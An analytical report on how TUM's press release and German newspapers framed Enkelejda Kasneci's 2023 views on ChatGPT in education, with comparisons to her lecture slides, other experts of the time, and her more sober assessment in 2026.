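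Practice has moved furthest ahead of the guidance in marking. pressetext's *Lehrer vergeben ungeprüft Noten durch KI*, on the October Bitkom survey, reports that one in five teachers had used AI to check assignments or exams, and that 7% of teachers had used it for grading without checking the result. If all of that 7% belong to the first group, about a third of the teachers who have marked with AI have at some point left its grades unchecked.

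Kasneci did not endorse this in her 2023 remark about help with correcting, and PEER gives comments instead of grades. The correlation of 0.74 with teachers' scores in her group's research is good enough for studying thousands of essays, where many errors cancel out, but it still allows serious mistakes about a single student. Newer models may agree with teachers more closely, and teachers also disagree with one another about essays, but a teacher who has not read an essay cannot explain its grade to the student.

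## How did the media present Kasneci's position?

TUM interviewed Kasneci in February 2023, put equity in the headline and issued the text as a press release, which other websites copied. Newspapers and broadcasters chose other headlines, some more dramatic and some more cautious.

### One interview on several websites

TUM posted the German text on idw, a service where universities publish their own announcements, with its press officer Klaus Becker as the sender. It posted the English text on its website and on Presseportal, a German press release site, where TUM labeled it "news release" and listed Becker as a contact. Phys.org also ran the English text.

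The copies are so close that all three English versions share a typing error in the first question, "It that the right way forward?" They also repeat the interviewer's inaccurate statement that New York had banned ChatGPT. The editors at phys.org made two small changes, replacing the equity headline with *Position paper on ChatGPT outlines opportunities for schools and universities*, which is nearly TUM's own subheading, and adding that the paper was on a preprint server.

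The copies contain no second source and no new question to Kasneci. An independent reporter would have chosen the questions, checked the point about New York and probably called someone who disagreed. All four websites carry the same interview, so its spread shows how well TUM distributes its news, not that four editors examined the argument and found it sound.

TUM's interviewer raised objections about language learning, cheating and the time that preparations would take, but didn't test the claim in the headline by asking whether ChatGPT might help privileged students more than disadvantaged ones.

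The claim in the headline is Kasneci's own, shortened from a sentence in her first answer, and her group went on using the idea. TUM-IAS's *Scientists Meet Scientists* (2023) announced a talk that June by her co-author Kathrin Sessler on "Generative AI for Educational Equity" and listed the press release as related reading.

Articles on other topics also used parts of the interview. One, in the magazine of Euroakademie, a group of private vocational schools, is about how AI can help learners get better grades and reduce teachers' workload. It quotes Kasneci's reply that such tools can promote an understanding of language. It also repeats her point about individual weaknesses and strengths, without naming her in that sentence.

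### What the headlines stressed

Editors usually write headlines, so a headline is better evidence of how an outlet framed Kasneci than of what she thought. *Rotary Magazin* came closest to TUM's position with "More opportunities than risks", though that headline also acknowledges risks. The FAZ gave both sides equal weight with "potential and risks". BR24's headline, "Can ChatGPT replace school?", makes the program sound like a rival to teachers, whereas Kasneci had described it in the TUM interview as a study partner and a help with correcting.

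*Handelsblatt* went furthest by announcing a revolution in traditional teaching. In the teaser that TUM reproduces, it complains that Germany is mainly discussing the risks while other countries are already working on this revolution. But the revolution in the article does not seem to be Kasneci's. In the rough translation on finance4uuu, "revolutionary" describes the work of Khan Academy, a US nonprofit that offers free online lessons. Its founder, Salman Khan, gets most of the space, and Kasneci appears only near the end.

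Journalists wrote about upheaval, but Kasneci's own circle used equally strong language. Sessler's talk, according to its abstract, would cover how generative AI can "revolutionize education for enhanced equality". Kasneci's chair also lists an interview under the title "AI Assistants Are Definitely Disrupting Education". This is probably the FAZ interview, which would mean that the same conversation circulated under both a balanced title and a dramatic one. When the chair announced a project for disadvantaged children in March 2025, it forecast that by 2035 there would be no job in Germany without AI.

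The optimism makes more sense alongside the rest of the German debate. In *Was bedeutet ChatGPT?*, Pretschner (2024) writes that public discussion in Germany put risks and worries first, perhaps typically for the country. He is a professor of software engineering at TUM, so this is a colleague's view, and it may not hold for all of the press. Schirmer, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Unterricht*, found a wider range of views, from complete rejection of the technology to its glorification. In its release, TUM openly replied to the worried side. It began with the dismay at schools and universities and then announced that language models "also" present many opportunities.

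By 2026 the framing was more sober. The *didacta* interview appeared as "Between Hype and Reality", and in TUM's summary Kasneci says that AI has not changed everyday school life as radically as public debate sometimes suggests. Many schools still lack stable networks, devices and teaching concepts for using AI systematically. This corrects the "revolution" headline and, to some extent, her own prediction on BR24.

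### The "Gamechanger" statement

TUM's page has a three-sentence quotation from Kasneci, taken from BR24. She calls ChatGPT an automation tool. She says she views it very positively and that it will be a "Gamechanger" in education. She adds that "we" must look closely at this solution ("genau anschauen").

The first sentence is modest. An automation tool can take over tasks, but nobody would expect one to run a class, so the sentence is a partial no to BR24's question. The second is bolder than anything in the TUM interview, where Kasneci said that ChatGPT *can* lead to more equity. Here she says that it *will* change education, and she clearly expects the change to be good.

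The last sentence is harder to interpret because "genau anschauen" could mean checking a product for faults before schools rely on it, or studying a promising one to make the most of it. The word "solution" suggests the second reading, but her call in the TUM interview for more research suggests the first. She may well have meant both.

In either case, she made a confident forecast and immediately asked for the examination that would test it. Quoting only "Gamechanger" makes her sound more certain than she was. Her chair kept the third sentence when it quoted her on its website.

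### What Kasneci told a university audience

A month after the TUM interview, Kasneci and Stephan Krusche, a TUM computer scientist and co-author of the position paper, presented a longer list of problems. Their lecture slides of 6 March, *ChatGPT* (Krusche and Kasneci, 2023), begin with recent news coverage of a law exam in Minnesota, bans in Western Australia's public schools and at a leading French university, and a survey in which 89% of 1,000 students used ChatGPT, then about three months old, for homework.

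According to the slides, ChatGPT relies on statistical patterns in its training data and has no knowledge of the world. It sometimes gives inaccurate or wrong answers without indicating that it has no result, and users should be careful with any references it supplies.

In these slides, Krusche and Kasneci ask whether AI could make education fairer. In favor, they list constant availability, support that fits the learner, low cost and empowerment. But on an earlier slide they warn that ChatGPT, then free, would probably cost money in the future, and they list "access" among the challenges. Readers could therefore work out an objection to TUM's headline from the slides, but the interview gave them no basis for it.

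The table compares the challenges on the slides with the TUM interview.

| Challenge on the slides | Treatment in the TUM interview |
|---|---|
| Bias and lack of fairness | Kasneci names bias as an issue for providers |
| Learners and teachers relying too much on the model | Absent, apart from general advice to stay critical |
| Lack of understanding, subject knowledge and critical thinking | She wants training for teachers and asks whether schools teach critical thinking |
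| Telling students' own answers from generated ones | She concedes that nobody can be certain homework is unaided |
| Dependence on technology | Absent |
| Cost of training and maintaining models | Absent |
| Data protection and security | She names both as issues for providers |
| Access | She assumes internet access and does not discuss cost |

Krusche and Kasneci do not specify whose thinking they mean in the entry on critical thinking, but it probably refers to users. If so, it appears to conflict with their slide on benefits, which lists support for developing critical thinking and problem-solving. Both outcomes are possible, depending on whether a student challenges the program's answer or copies it.

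TUM's interview keeps several reservations, but they come late and are mostly demands on researchers and companies. The most serious omission is that Kasneci never says outright that ChatGPT gives false answers, although she tells schools to teach children to check information.

*ChatGPT in schools and universities*, an undated interview published by bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, includes results from the institute's survey of internet users. Only half of the adult school pupils and 56% of the university students knew that AI-generated results can be factually wrong. The figure for pupils is approximate because the survey included only 252 of them.

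The slides are not more cautious on every point. One states the thesis that ChatGPT cannot pass a good exam, which is a stronger claim than Kasneci's remark to TUM about exam quality. Another includes a discussion question about whether to ban ChatGPT in university exams or integrate it, a question she had answered firmly for schools. Lecturers can also spend an hour on problems that a short interview has to skip, so the difference in length alone is not evidence that TUM hid anything.

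The available copies of the TUM interview kept the conditions that TUM had printed, so the charge that the media removed Kasneci's reservations does not hold for these texts. The focus had already narrowed when TUM turned a paper on opportunities and challenges into an interview about opportunities. The headlines in *Rotary Magazin*, the FAZ and *SPIEGEL* are not enough to judge whether their articles kept her reservations.

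### Kasneci among other experts in 2023

Kasneci was not alone in opposing bans. The Deutsches Schulportal, a German website about schools, published an interview with the media researcher Felicitas Macgilchrist on 25 January, five days before the position paper appeared. The headline was about whether to ban ChatGPT or work with it. According to Universität Gießen's *Linksammlung zum Thema ChatGPT & Schule*, a list of resources for teachers, the interview covered ethical problems, types of assignment and critical reflection. In stol.it's *Künstliche Intelligenz wie Eltern ihre Kinder sensibilisieren können*, an article for parents, Macgilchrist advises against a complete ban because it becomes even harder to talk with children about ChatGPT if they use it anyway.

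The Gießen list also shows that Kasneci was one of many commentators. Its compiler finished it nine days after the TUM interview and included neither her nor the position paper, but twice recommended Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics in Kiel. The compiler does not claim that the list is complete.

In their introduction to the bidt interview, the editors call bans "neither sensible nor enforceable". The AI researcher Ute Schmid and Kasneci's TUM colleague Dirk Heckmann then give their own reasons. Heckmann argues that a ban would interfere with fundamental rights, including equal opportunities, and that nobody can effectively monitor AI use in homework. In his March 2023 slides, he had cited equal opportunity as an argument against unrestricted use. The two positions are compatible if equal opportunity rules out both a blanket ban and unrestricted use.

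Schmid also brought up Wikipedia, but was less reassuring than Kasneci. She thought a broad debate about education in the digital age had been overdue for two decades, since search engines, Wikipedia and machine translation arrived. If she is right, schools got through the alarm over Wikipedia without doing the work that Kasneci was now asking of them.

Schmid also worried that students who let ChatGPT help with programming homework might never acquire the basic skills. Florian Schultz-Pernice, an education researcher at LMU Munich, made a related point in LMU's *What should we make of the chatbot ChatGPT?* (2023), published two weeks after the TUM interview. Like Kasneci, he expected AI to help with correcting and free teachers' time. But he thought that to benefit from it, learners needed basic skills, competence in the subject, and the will to use it for learning rather than to avoid learning.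 Kasneci's advice in 2026 to learn first and use AI afterwards is very similar, so on this point she moved toward the view he had already published.

In the LMU article, the computational linguist Barbara Plank was more open than Kasneci about technical faults, naming bias and hallucination, in which a model produces illogical or irrelevant answers. In the same article, the computer scientist Albrecht Schmidt compared AI to writing, which only a few people could use for a long time after its invention, and wanted as many people as possible to benefit from AI from the start. His view is close to Kasneci's case for equity, but he also co-wrote the position paper, so his agreement is not independent support.

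Kasneci stood out by making equity her main argument and saying that ChatGPT could achieve it. Others were more tentative. At the event documented in Deutscher Ethikrat's *KI im Klassenzimmer* (2023), the moderator, Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt, only asked whether generative AI might bring schools closer to equity and inclusion. The philosopher Judith Simon told the same audience that the effects differ between groups and that already vulnerable people need particular attention. By January 2023, the Swiss education researcher Beat Döbeli Honegger had written an assessment that the Gießen list tags with "Kompetenzschere", a widening gap in skills, which was a worry Kasneci had come to share by 2026.

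Kasneci's group had already built a tool for schoolchildren, PEER. Schmid and Heckmann were still planning their projects, a study of how students learn programming while using ChatGPT and a model exam procedure, respectively. In 2023 Kasneci mentioned PEER as an example when she told teachers to try the public programs. By 2026, according to TUM's summary, tools designed around how children learn had become a central demand. One of her group's projects is SARAkids, a reading assistant for children that uses eye tracking, Kasneci's original specialty.
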